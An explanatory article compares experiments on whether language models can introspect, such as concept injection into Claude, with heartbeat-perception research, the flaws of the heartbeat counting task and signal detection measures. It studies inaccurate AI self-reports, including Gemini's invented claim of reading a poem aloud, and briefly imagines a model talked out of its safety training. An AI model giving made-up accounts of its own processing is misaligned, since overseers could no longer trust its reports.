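# Testing whether language models can introspect: lessons from heartbeat perception research and meta-d′

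## What would it mean for a language model to introspect, and why compare it with feeling a heartbeat?

Introspection is the capacity to observe one's own mental states. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about its nature in humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some think it is closely related to consciousness and others think it is an elaborate illusion. In the last few years, researchers have asked a narrower question about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. When a model makes a statement about itself, such as that it is unsure of an answer, is the statement ever correct because of something that happened inside the network? A fluent statement isn't enough to show this, because the training text is full of people describing their own minds and a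 model can imitate them.

In one trial from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey had added a pattern of numbers associated with text in capital letters. The model answered that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. When Lindsey added nothing, the model answered that it detected no injected thought.

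The answer was right, but the model could have reached it in several ways. Perhaps it had some internal access to the added pattern. Perhaps it found its own first few words odd and inferred the injection from them (though on this trial it claimed to notice something before it mentioned shouting). It may have guessed, which would have been reasonable after reading in the prompt that injections happen. Or the added numbers might have made "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Naming the right concept gives limited help in choosing between these explanations, because a model with a strong pattern for shouting tends to talk about shouting anyway. Lindsey thinks the noticing needs explaining more than the naming does. The model also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which nobody can check.

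### Giving the experimenter a known state to ask about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes new numbers from the existing ones and adds them to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, a sampling program picks one, and the process repeats. The numbers between input and output are called activations, or hidden states. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, but patterns across thousands of them often do. For example, researchers can find a pattern that is associated with bread or the sea.

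Concept injection uses such patterns. Lindsey drew up a random list of 50 words, gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each word, and recorded the activations at one layer, on the token just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words removes whatever all such prompts have in common. What remains is a list of numbers, a vector, that stands for the word:

v(word) = activations for that word − average activations for other words

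For less tidy concepts, such as capital letters, Lindsey took the activations for a prompt that contained the concept and subtracted those for a matching ordinary prompt.

In the test itself the experimenter asks about injected thoughts and, while the model processes the question and writes its reply, adds the vector to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h becomes h + α · v(word)

The number α sets the strength of the injection. On a sham trial everything is the same except that the experimenter adds nothing.

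If a chatbot says it feels uncertain, there is usually nothing to check the statement against. With injection, the experimenter knows the right answer because they decide whether a concept is present and which one. Any difference between injected and sham trials must therefore be caused by the injection. The method still has flaws. Lindsey points out that a vector may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one, and that injected vectors don't occur in training or ordinary use.

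### What each definition counts as success

Researchers who agree on what happened in a trial may still disagree on whether to call it introspection, because their definitions exclude different things.

The most permissive definition, which Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call "lightweight" in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They apply it to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then said its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. This case fails because Gemini had not read anything aloud, and the description most likely came from the way human writers talk about their work. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature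 was high or low. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a high value gives unlikely words more of a chance. The model has no direct access to this setting. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants, judged how wild it was, and answered accordingly. Its answers were not always right, but when they were, the temperature had affected the style of the sentence, which in turn had affected the answer. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

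Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a thought experiment. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, yet hardly anyone would call this introspection, since anybody in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue that, in practice, a self-report adds nothing to an outside evaluation if an outsider could have produced it with no more computation.

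Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, also thinks the temperature case may be inference from past behaviour. Zakharova's deeper objection to calling it introspection is that genuine introspection needs a persisting subject, which current models lack. No experiment on the accuracy of reports could answer this objection, because it concerns what "introspection" should mean for a self. Researchers can still ask how a report came about without settling that question.

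Lindsey has four criteria for introspection. One is accuracy, which means that the model's description of its own state must be true. Another is grounding, which means that the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model says it is a transformer-based language model only because it learned that sentence in training, its description is accurate but not grounded. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use roughly these two criteria alone, reserving "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and causally grounded.

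Lindsey's next criterion is internality, which requires the state to influence the report inside the network rather than through text the model has already written. Suppose a user has talked a model out of its safety training, and the model reports that something is wrong because its own replies look strange. This report fails the criterion because any reader of the conversation could notice the same thing. The temperature case also fails this criterion.

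The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to establish. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it so that it tends to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the network represented the model as having that thought before the word appeared. Lindsey wants the report to derive from an internal representation of the thought, something like "a thought about love", but concedes that the experiments do not show such representations directly. The argument for them is indirect and rests on the wording of the question. When the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, an impulse to say "love" gives it no obvious reason to say "yes", so the network must do some further processing to produce that answer.

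Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the further processing needs to be anything special. They require privileged access and second-order computation. They define privileged access as the report depending on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, so cues in the prompt cannot be enough to pass the test. Concept injection meets this condition by design, because the text is identical on injected and sham trials. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation. Using an internal state is not enough, since a transformer uses its hidden states for everything. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable reads the answer off its hidden states, but this isn't considered introspection.

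They compare introspection with what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They contrast this with a simple alarm. If adding a vector makes the activations unusually large, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold would be right nearly every time. The state would directly cause the report, but the rule would still not monitor the state as such. Counting correct reports cannot distinguish the alarm from a monitor. That requires trials on which the two would behave differently and, ultimately, evidence about the network's internal organisation.

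The table applies four of these definitions to three cases. Comșa and Shanahan judge the temperature case themselves, as do Song and colleagues. Lindsey judges the "love" case, and Singh and colleagues judge the alarm case. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Temperature judged from the model's own text | A bare impulse to say "love" | An alarm set off by large activations |
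|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Song and colleagues | Does not count | Depends on how cheaply an outsider could find out | Depends on how cheaply an outsider could find out |
| Lindsey | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear: does the alarm represent the state? |
| Singh and colleagues | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

From here on, "introspection" means a report about an internal state that is accurate because it depends on that state through an internal route. This definition requires accuracy, grounding and internality, which experiments can test, and it excludes the thermometer. It leaves second-order computation as a separate question because philosophers don't agree on what makes one state a representation of another, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. If the definition depended on the answer, we couldn't yet test whether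 a model meets it.

### Why the heartbeat is a useful comparison

Interoception is the perception of signals from inside one's own body, such as the heartbeat, breathing or a full stomach. Psychologists measuring how well people do this face the same problem as in the capital-letters trial, because only the person can say whether they feel their heart beating. But an electrocardiogram (ECG) detects each beat through electrodes on the skin. This gives researchers an independent record to check the person's reports against, much as a record of injections does for a language model's reports.

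Correct reports of heartbeats and correct reports by a language model about itself also have similar rival explanations. Somebody who reports heartbeats correctly may feel them, estimate their number, guess, or say "yes, I felt that" to most things. In the best-known test, the heartbeat counting task, people silently count their heartbeats and the researcher compares the count with a recording. Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat-Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, note that people who know their heart rate can appear to sense their heartbeats on this test without feeling them. Psychologists needed decades to work through the consequences, and anyone testing language models can use what they learned.

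Introspection and heartbeat perception are comparable only in how they are measured. Comșa and Shanahan remark that traditional philosophical accounts treat the two abilities as different in kind, because interoception reaches the mind through the body and introspection is supposedly direct. The reference for checking reports also differs, since the heart beats regardless of the experiment, while the injected concept is present only because the experimenter put it there.

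A psychological test can have low construct validity or low reliability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, and reliability is the degree to which it gives the same score when repeated. *Factors Linking Interoception and Sleep Across the Adult Lifespan* describes a heartbeat test with steps to improve both. Participants pressed a key each time they felt their heart beat, for 60 seconds, while an ECG recorded their heartbeats. For validity, they held their breath in one condition, which makes the heartbeat easier to feel, so that the score would depend more on feeling it. They did each condition twice to make the score more reliable.

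A test can be reliable without being valid. A person who always reports 70 heartbeats a minute, because they once read that this is normal, will get much the same score on Monday and on Friday as long as their pulse stays steady, but the score doesn't measure how well they feel their heartbeat. Consistent answers are even easier to get from a language model. If the sampling program always takes the most probable token, a model will usually repeat its answer to the same prompt word for word, and the repetition adds no evidence that the answer came from introspection. A valid test of a lasting ability does have to be reliable, though, because a score that varies widely from one session to the next cannot be a good measure of that ability.

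A valid test also requires deciding which ability it is meant to measure. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* lists several levels at which researchers can study interoception: the quality of the nerve signal, its representation in the brain, the sensing of it, and a person's beliefs about it. Someone may have a correct belief about how fast their heart is beating without sensing it. The corresponding distinction for a language model is between having a concept in its activations and registering that the concept is there.

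### Separating sensitivity from a leaning towards "yes"

A plain score mixes an observer's ability to tell that something is present with the observer's readiness to say so. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the mid-twentieth century, measures the two separately.

Some trials must contain the signal and others must not. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials on which the observer answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of no-signal trials on which the observer answers "yes". In an injection experiment, H comes from the injected trials and F from the sham trials.

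The theory treats each trial as delivering some amount of evidence, which varies at random. Without a signal the evidence follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. With a signal the curve has the same shape but sits further to the right, centred on d′ (read "d-prime"). The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k. The distance d′ is what the researcher wants to know, since it measures how far apart the two situations are for this observer. To recover it from the answers one uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(31%) about −0.5 and z(93%) about 1.48. On these assumptions z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

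d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The leaning has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

This equals k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. The observer leans towards "yes" when c is negative, towards "no" when it is positive, and neither way when it is 0.

Take three observers, each with equal numbers of signal and no-signal trials.

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers | d′ | c |
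|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ready to say "yes" | 93% | 69% | 62% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | about −2.3 |

The observer who always says "yes" ranks first by hit rate alone. By share of correct answers, the neutral observer ranks above the one with 93% hits. Yet these two are equally good at telling signal from no signal, with a d′ of about 1 each, and differ only in how much evidence they need before saying "yes". For the observer in the last row, d′ can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials, separately for signal and no-signal trials. With 50 trials of each kind, both rates become 50.5/51, or 99%, and d′ is zero.

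The method has limits that matter for language models. If the two curves differ in width, d′ will shift with the threshold after all. And d′ measures only how well the answers separate the two kinds of trial: the alarm that fires on large activations would get an excellent one. (A related measure, meta-d′, applies the same reasoning to an observer's confidence in their own answers.)

A signal can also shift the threshold for answering "yes". A tone in a hearing test does not normally do this, but an injected vector might make "yes" more likely on exactly the trials where the experimenter adds it. Hits would then rise while false alarms on sham trials stayed low, so d′ would go up even though the model had detected nothing. Sham trials cannot reveal this problem because they contain no injection. Lindsey therefore also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the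 model would normally answer "no". A general push towards "yes" should make "yes" more common there too.

All of this requires trials without a signal. A living person's heart is always beating, so the counting task has no such trials and therefore no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′.

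## Why can people score well at counting heartbeats they do not feel?

Without a false-alarm rate, researchers who use the heartbeat counting task have to score it some other way. In the version that Schandry published in 1981, a participant sits still and counts from one signal to the next, without touching their wrist or neck. Researchers often use intervals of 25, 35 and 45 seconds, and they don't tell the participant how long each one lasts. For every interval they calculate

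score = 1 − |recorded − counted| / recorded

and then average the results. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error matters, and not whether the count was too high or too low. A perfect count scores 1 and a count of zero scores 0.

Suppose a heart beats 51 times in 45 seconds, or 68 times a minute. The table shows how three people with this heart rate would score.

| What the person does | Answer | Score |
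|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing, and assumes a rate of 64 beats a minute | 48 | 0.94 |
| Feels nothing, and counts seconds | 45 | 0.88 |
| Feels 20 beats and reports only those | 20 | 0.39 |

The only person who felt any heartbeats gets the lowest score. Some researchers instead divide the error by the average of the recorded and counted beats, which widens the gap. The person who assumes 64 beats a minute still scores 0.94, but the score of the person who felt 20 beats drops to 0.13.

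Schandry's instructions allowed guessing, since he asked participants for "counted or estimated" heartbeats (Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille, 2018, *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*). Many later researchers dropped the word "estimated", but often didn't tell participants what to do if they felt nothing.

The counting task has no chance level, because a guess can earn almost any score depending on how close it is to the true count. Nackley and Friedman (2026), in *Operationalizing the Mind–Body Connection*, gave the task to 34 students, who scored 0.47 on average. The paper describes this average as below the 50% expected from uninformed guessing, but 50% is the chance level for a question with two equally likely answers.

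### Separating the heart rate from beliefs about it

People know roughly how fast a heart beats at rest and that it speeds up during exercise, so they tend to give similar answers whether they feel their heartbeats or estimate from this knowledge. To find out which they rely on, researchers have to change either the sensation or the knowledge and keep the other the same.

Ring and Brener (1996), in *Influence of beliefs about heart rate and actual heart rate*, asked people how they thought posture and exercise affected their heart rate. They then used posture and exercise to change the participants' heart rates during the counting task. On average, the counts were closer to what participants believed their heart rates to be than to their actual heart rates.

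Practice with feedback improves heartbeat counting scores, apparently by teaching people their heart rate rather than how to feel their heartbeats. Ring, Brener and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of heartbeat feedback on beliefs about heart rate*, compared two kinds of feedback. Immediate feedback marked each contraction of the heart as it happened, so participants could learn which sensation went with a beat. Delayed feedback was equally accurate about the heart rate but did not mark the contractions as they happened, so it could only teach participants how fast their hearts were beating. Counting improved by similar amounts with both.

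False feedback about heart rate also affects counting scores. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback*, Phillips, Jones and colleagues (1999) gave 60 men fast, slow or no feedback before the counting task. Those who received slow feedback did worse than the others, but the groups did not differ on a heartbeat detection task, in which people judge whether signals coincide with their heartbeats. This would make sense if people already tend to report too few beats, since a slow example would lead them to report even fewer.

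The clearest experiment changed people's heart rates directly. *Dissociating beliefs about heart rates and actual heart rates* (Windmann, Schonecke and colleagues, 1999) studied 50 patients with cardiac pacemakers, recruited during routine check-ups. While the patients were lying down, the experimenters set the pacemakers by remote control to 50, 75 or 110 beats a minute, in varying order and without telling the patients. They changed the rate in steps of at most 15 beats a minute to avoid a sudden jump. At each setting, the patients counted their heartbeats in two 30-second intervals.

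| Pacemaker setting | Actual beats per minute | Counted beats per minute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 52 | 0.72 |
| 75 | 76 | 54 | 0.70 |
| 110 | 109 | 59 | 0.54 |

(The actual rate at the lowest setting was above 50 mainly because a pacemaker cannot slow down a heart that already beats faster.)

Between the lowest and highest settings, the actual rate rose by 48 beats a minute and the count by 7. The patients gave much the same count at the two lower settings, but their scores were also nearly the same, 0.72 and 0.70, so someone who saw only those scores would wrongly conclude that the patients had followed the change. At the lowest setting 36% of them counted too many beats, and at the middle one only 10% did. The formula treats overcounting and undercounting alike, so this shift barely affected the average score.

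There are two reasons for some caution. First, the men's counts rose from 53 to 65 beats a minute, about a quarter of the real increase, so some of them may have felt something, although the women's counts hardly changed. Second, the patients were around 70 years old on average and may have been unusually insensitive to their hearts. Windmann and colleagues reply that 21 younger, healthy people scored about the same as the patients did at the middle setting. This is only partly reassuring, because equal scores need not mean equal sensitivity when it is unclear what the score measures.

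Concept injection in language models follows the same logic as the pacemaker experiment, since the experimenter changes the internal state without changing the prompt.

### Counting seconds instead of heartbeats

Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille had 123 students do the counting task twice, the second time without guessing. After the first round, which used ordinary instructions, the students rated how often they had used each of three strategies, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Counting beats felt at a specific place in the body averaged 3.6, estimating the heart rate when they felt nothing averaged 3.0, and counting beats felt in a diffuse way averaged 2.2. About 92% said they had estimated at least sometimes. In the second round, the experimenters insisted that they count only beats they really felt, even if that meant reporting none.

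The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. The more participants had relied on estimating their heartbeats rather than feeling them, the more their scores fell. Heart rates hardly changed, from 78 beats a minute to 75, but the number of beats participants reported fell from 47 a minute to 22.

Strict instructions may also make people reluctant to report beats that they feel only faintly, so we can't conclude that exactly half of the original score came from guessing. In signal detection terms, their criterion may rise while their sensitivity stays the same. An earlier experiment by Ehlers and colleagues shows that the criterion can affect scores, which were much lower when people reported only the beats they felt confidently than when they reported all the beats they felt.

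Further evidence that people estimate their heartbeats comes from research on their sense of time. Earlier studies usually found little or no correlation between how accurately people judge time and how well they score at counting heartbeats, and some researchers took this as evidence that participants don't count seconds. *Contribution of Time Estimation and Knowledge to Heartbeat Counting Task Performance* (Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues, 2020) points out that this comparison can't show whether they do, because someone who counts seconds perfectly will score 1 if their heart beats 60 times a minute but only 0.75 if it beats 80 times. The study therefore compared the raw number of heartbeats each person reported with the raw number of seconds the same person counted in a separate task.

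For 120 of the students in the experiment above, the correlation between these numbers was 0.41 under ordinary instructions and 0.08 under the strict ones. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) In a separate British sample of 194 people, who had been told not to count seconds or guess, it was 0.19. The students' reports of their usual resting heart rate were similarly correlated with the number of heartbeats they counted, at 0.27 under ordinary instructions and 0.02 under strict ones. Greater caution alone would explain lower counts, but it doesn't obviously explain why the counts were barely correlated with people's sense of time and their beliefs about their heart rate under the strict instructions. We cannot tell from the correlations how many people guessed, or which ones.

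A later result in *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* fits this account. Under ordinary instructions, people with higher counting scores also tended to give higher estimates of their heart rate, relative to their actual heart rate, on a separate test. If most people report too few beats, believing their heart is fast will usually bring their count closer to the recorded number.

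### What undercounting does to the score

Most people report too few heartbeats. *Interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task are problematic* (Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues, 2018) combined four experiments with 572 students and found that over 95% undercounted. On average, the students reported about 50 beats a minute when the real number was about 77.

When a count is too low, the size of the error is simply recorded − counted, and the formula reduces to

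score = counted / recorded

So for nearly everyone, the score is the proportion of their heartbeats that they reported. This resembles a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. A person can raise it by feeling more beats or by being more willing to count a vague flutter as a beat. Of the 25 people who overcounted, 22 were in the top fifth of scorers.

*A Heartfelt Response* (Corneille, Desmedt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an eye test in which the letters "HB" flash on all 100 trials. Of two patients, one says the letters are present on 99% of trials and the other on 1%. If the test were scored like the heartbeat counting task, the first would appear to have nearly perfect eyesight and the second would appear nearly blind, yet they may be equally unable to see the letters.

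The simplified formula also gives better scores to people with slower hearts, even if they feel no more heartbeats than others. Someone who always answers 48 for a 45-second interval will score 0.94 if their heart beats 51 times, 0.80 if it beats 60 times and 0.64 if it beats 75 times. In the data of Zamariola and colleagues, scores and heart rate correlated at −0.36.

They also reported that the correlation between counted and recorded heartbeats was only 0.16. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If everyone felt a fixed share of their heartbeats, say 30% for one person and 90% for another, every count would depend on real sensations, but the large differences between people could still keep the correlation low. The pacemaker experiment avoids this problem because it compares each person with themselves.

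Ainley, Tsakiris and colleagues (2020), who use the task in their research, accept in a comment on the paper that people undercount but reject its other criticisms. They argue that the correlation between score and heart rate is spurious, because the score is a ratio whose denominator is the number of recorded heartbeats. Zimprich, Nusser and Pollatos (2020), in *Are interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task problematic?*, also warn that analyses of ratios can mislead.

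Zamariola and colleagues divided participants into fifths by score and concluded that the task could not distinguish between people in the top 60%. After the critics reanalysed the data, Corneille and colleagues, who include all four original authors, withdrew this one conclusion as unwarranted.

They did not concede the point about heart rate. They argued that if the formula itself produces the correlation, the problem is worse, because any trait associated with a slow heart, such as physical fitness, could then appear to be linked to good heartbeat perception.

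This reply is convincing within limits. The correlation appeared again in new Belgian data (−0.32 under ordinary instructions) but not in the British sample. Undercounting was much more consistent, with 96% to 100% of people in each new dataset reporting too few beats.

### The case for the task, and Murphy's replies

Defenders also point to evidence that the task works. Murphy (2023), a psychologist who relied on the task in much of her early work, reviews their arguments in *Interoception*.

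Retest reliability is one of them. When people repeat the task, the correlation between their scores ranges from about 0.41 to 0.81, and the upper end would be respectable for a psychological test. Murphy replies that people's beliefs about their heart rate are also stable and would produce stable scores. She adds that heartbeat perception is supposed to vary partly with a person's current state, so very stable scores would be a little surprising.

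Two of the experiments above support her. In Windmann and colleagues' study, patients' scores at the lowest pacemaker setting correlated at about 0.5 with their scores at the middle setting, but not significantly with those at the highest. The scores were fairly consistent only while the heart stayed near an ordinary rate. Desmedt and colleagues found that scores from different time intervals agreed closely under ordinary instructions, with an internal consistency of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Under strict instructions, which halved the average score, it was 0.93. Reliability was therefore almost the same whether or not the instructions left room for guessing, so the researchers could not have used it to tell whether they were measuring guessing or heartbeat perception.

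Counting scores are also related to activity in the insula, a region that processes signals from the body, and to the heartbeat-evoked potential, an electrical response in the brain that follows each heartbeat. But paying attention to the heart changes this response too, so a person who concentrates hard and feels nothing might show the same response, as might someone whose heart produces a stronger signal. Murphy also accuses defenders of reading the literature selectively. The only study in a meta-analysis that compared the response with both counting and detection scores found no relation with either.

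Murphy considers brain stimulation the defenders' best evidence, at least at first sight. Magnetic pulses intended to disrupt the areas involved in interoception made people worse at counting heartbeats, but the experiment had no control task. The pulses might have impaired attention, memory or the sense of time, any of which would affect a count. It is also unclear which areas the pulses reached.

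Haslacher, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations*, applied weak alternating currents to the front of the head in 24 people. The timing of the current affected how well they detected heartbeats, but not how well they noticed an odd tone in a sequence. However, they were right on only about 49% of the tone trials, with a d′ of about zero. This made the tone task a poor control, because stimulation could hardly have made them worse at it. The experiment also did not involve counting, so it supports the counting task only indirectly.

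The last argument is that scores are related to emotion and stress as theories of interoception predict. *Interoception and stress* (Schulz and Vögele, 2015) lists several experiments in which counting scores rose when people gave a speech or waited to give one. Murphy calls this reasoning circular, since researchers trust the task because it fits the theory and then use results from the task to support the theory. Psychologists routinely validate tests by checking whether they behave as a theory predicts, which is reasonable if the theory has independent support, but much of the support for this theory comes from the counting task itself.

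The stress results also have another explanation. People know that fear makes the heart race, so they may report more beats whether or not they feel them. In one experiment that Schulz and Vögele list, 42 people took a stress test involving ice-cold water. Stress raised their scores on the counting task but lowered them on a detection task, which is hard to explain if both tasks measure how well people feel their hearts.

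### How guessers can create a false result or hide a true one

Researchers have used counting scores to study anxiety, depression and alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Individual studies do find links. For example, Scarpazza, Zangrossi and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia*, found that counting scores helped to predict alexithymia among 182 healthy people. But they also cite a meta-analysis by Trevisan and colleagues that found no significant relation in the general population. Murphy reports that, across the wider literature, large meta-analyses show no relation between counting scores and the measures they should in theory predict. PsyPost's *Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression* covers a more recent study with a similar result.

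These null results might mean that the theory is wrong, or that the task does not measure what the theory is about. It is hard to tell which, because every sample contains some people who feel their heartbeats and some who guess well, in unknown proportions. The results therefore don't show that heartbeat perception is unrelated to mental health.

A simple model shows what this does. Let p be the share of participants who answer by feeling their heartbeats, and assume that perceivers and guessers have the same average and spread on both the counting task and a questionnaire. The correlation in the whole sample is then

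r(all) = p · r(perceivers) + (1 − p) · r(guessers)

Suppose that heartbeat perception scores correlate with the questionnaire trait at 0.40 among perceivers, and that guessers' scores are unrelated to it. If 30% of participants are perceivers, the researcher will find a correlation of only 0.12. Detecting a correlation of 0.40 with 80% probability takes about 47 people, but detecting one of 0.12 takes about 540, so most studies of ordinary size would miss it.

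Now suppose that the trait is unrelated to feeling heartbeats but has a correlation of 0.40 with guessing well. With the same 30% of perceivers, the researcher will see a correlation of 0.28. They would also see 0.28 if the trait had a correlation of 0.40 with feeling heartbeats and none with guessing well, and 70% of participants were perceivers. The researcher can't use the scores to distinguish these two cases. If the proportion of perceivers varies between studies, the results will vary too, even if every researcher uses the same method.

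Murphy gives intelligence as an example of such a trait. More intelligent people tend to know more accurately how fast a heart beats, which improves their scores. Desmedt and colleagues suggest that depression could affect scores in a similar way. People with depressive symptoms tend to underestimate how much time has passed, so if they use elapsed time to estimate their heartbeats, they will report too few and score lower. A researcher could easily mistake their lower scores for a weaker sense of the body.

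Excluding low scorers does not solve the problem. Some researchers might accept only people who score above 0.85 or 0.90, but Murphy knows of no evidence that this removes the guessers, and the person in the first example scored 0.94 without feeling any heartbeats. Researchers could also measure time estimation and beliefs about heart rate separately and correct for them statistically. Desmedt and colleagues propose a way to do this, but warn that it becomes hard to say what the remaining score represents.

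Murphy concludes that the task "tells us nothing about cardiac interoceptive accuracy". This may be slightly too strong, since she also thinks that people who feel their heartbeats are less likely to score badly, but it seems right for comparing individuals or groups. She is leaving her remaining counting data unpublished because she thinks that published work should advance the field and that nobody can trust results from this task. Withholding data usually distorts a literature because researchers tend to hold back disappointing results, but her reason applies whatever the data show. The data could still have helped people who study guessing. Desmedt and colleagues compared heartbeats with seconds in a British sample from one of Murphy's earlier studies.

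## Did later heartbeat tests solve the problem?

The heartbeat detection task blocks guessing by making the heart rate useless as a clue. In its most common form, the two-alternative task, a participant hears a short series of tones on each trial, one for every heartbeat, and says whether the tones were in time with their heart. On a "synchronous" trial, each tone comes about 200 milliseconds after the R-wave, the tall spike on an ECG just before the heart contracts, because this is roughly when people feel the beat on average. On an "asynchronous" trial, it comes about 500 milliseconds after the R-wave. The tones follow the participant's heart rate on both kinds of trial, so knowing that their heart beats 68 times a minute doesn't help them tell which kind they are hearing.

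Unlike counting, the task also has trials on which "yes" is wrong, so researchers can calculate d′. *The New Measures of Interoceptive Accuracy* (Desmedt, Luminet and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about one person in four reaches a d′ of 0.75, the usual threshold for saying that someone detects their heartbeats.

### People feel the same beat at different times

Some people who fail these tests may feel their heartbeats well. The pulse takes time to travel through the body and people feel it in different places, so the delay at which a tone seems to coincide with a heartbeat varies from about 0 to 400 milliseconds. To someone at the upper end of this range, the asynchronous tones seem closer to the heartbeat than the synchronous ones. If they answer by what they feel, they will be wrong on nearly every trial and get a large negative d′. In one experiment that Adams and colleagues cite,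 d′ ranged from −4.48 to 4.48. Guessing produces a d′ near zero, so a strongly negative value is evidence that the person feels something. Most researchers would still classify that person as feeling nothing.

Researchers could accept consistent answers in either direction, but this would not help a person whose heartbeats match neither series of tones. If that person follows the instructions, they will answer "no" every time and get a d′ of zero. Concept injection has a similar weakness, since the experimenter decides which word correctly names a vector that may represent something else in the model.

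One remedy is to test several delays without deciding in advance which is correct. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants judged 120 series of five tones, 20 at each of six delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. The score is the width of the band of delays that contains the middle half of a person's "yes" answers, so a narrow band means the person kept choosing similar delays. The average width was 287 milliseconds, and only 10% of participants differed from chance. Results were better in an older comparison that Adams and colleagues describe, where 50% and 54% of people passed two versions with several delays and 33% passed the two-alternative task.

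These tests take a long time. Even for the simpler two-alternative task, Kleckner, Wormwood and colleagues concluded from data on 174 people that a reliable score needs at least 40 trials (*Methodological recommendations for a heartbeat detection-based measure of interoceptive sensitivity*). The six delays also leave part of the interval between heartbeats untested. At 60 beats a minute, heartbeats are 1,000 milliseconds apart, but the last tone comes only 500 milliseconds after a beat.

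### The Phase Adjustment Task

In the Phase Adjustment Task, participants hear one tone per heartbeat, starting at a random delay, and turn a dial to move the tones anywhere in the interval between two heartbeats. When the tones seem to coincide with their heartbeats, they confirm the setting, and the next trial starts at another random delay. No single answer is right or wrong, but someone who feels their heart should keep returning to about the same delay, while someone who feels nothing could stop anywhere.

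To measure this consistency, researchers treat the time from one heartbeat to the next as a full circle. If the chosen delay is d and the time between heartbeats is p, the angle is

θ = 360° × d / p

Each trial becomes an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction θ, and the score R is the length of the average arrow:

R = √[(average of cos θ)² + (average of sin θ)²]

Four trials at 80°, 90°, 90° and 100° give an R of 0.99, while four at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° cancel out and give 0. The researchers then simulate thousands of people who choose at random, and classify participants as feeling their heartbeats if their R is higher than 95% of the simulated scores.

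Researchers usually calculate R in two ways, because some people seem to feel the beat at a fixed delay and others at a fixed fraction of the heartbeat cycle. For example, a delay of 240 milliseconds in a 1,200-millisecond cycle is longer than one of 140 milliseconds in a 700-millisecond cycle, but both are one fifth of the cycle.

The original task runs on a phone and detects the pulse from a finger held over the camera, but pressing on the phone might help people feel the pulse in their fingertip. In *The Electrocardiogram‐Based Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)*, Hodgetts, Gallicchio and colleagues (2026) replaced the camera with ECG electrodes. Their 91 participants first matched tones to vibrations on the back of the hand, which showed whether they understood the task and could judge timing. The 84 who passed then did 28 trials with their own heartbeats. Fourteen of them (16.7%) beat the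 threshold on at least one of eight scoring methods, and ten did so on all eight. About 5% of people choosing at random would beat the threshold, or about four in a group of this size, so a few of the fourteen may not have felt their heartbeats.

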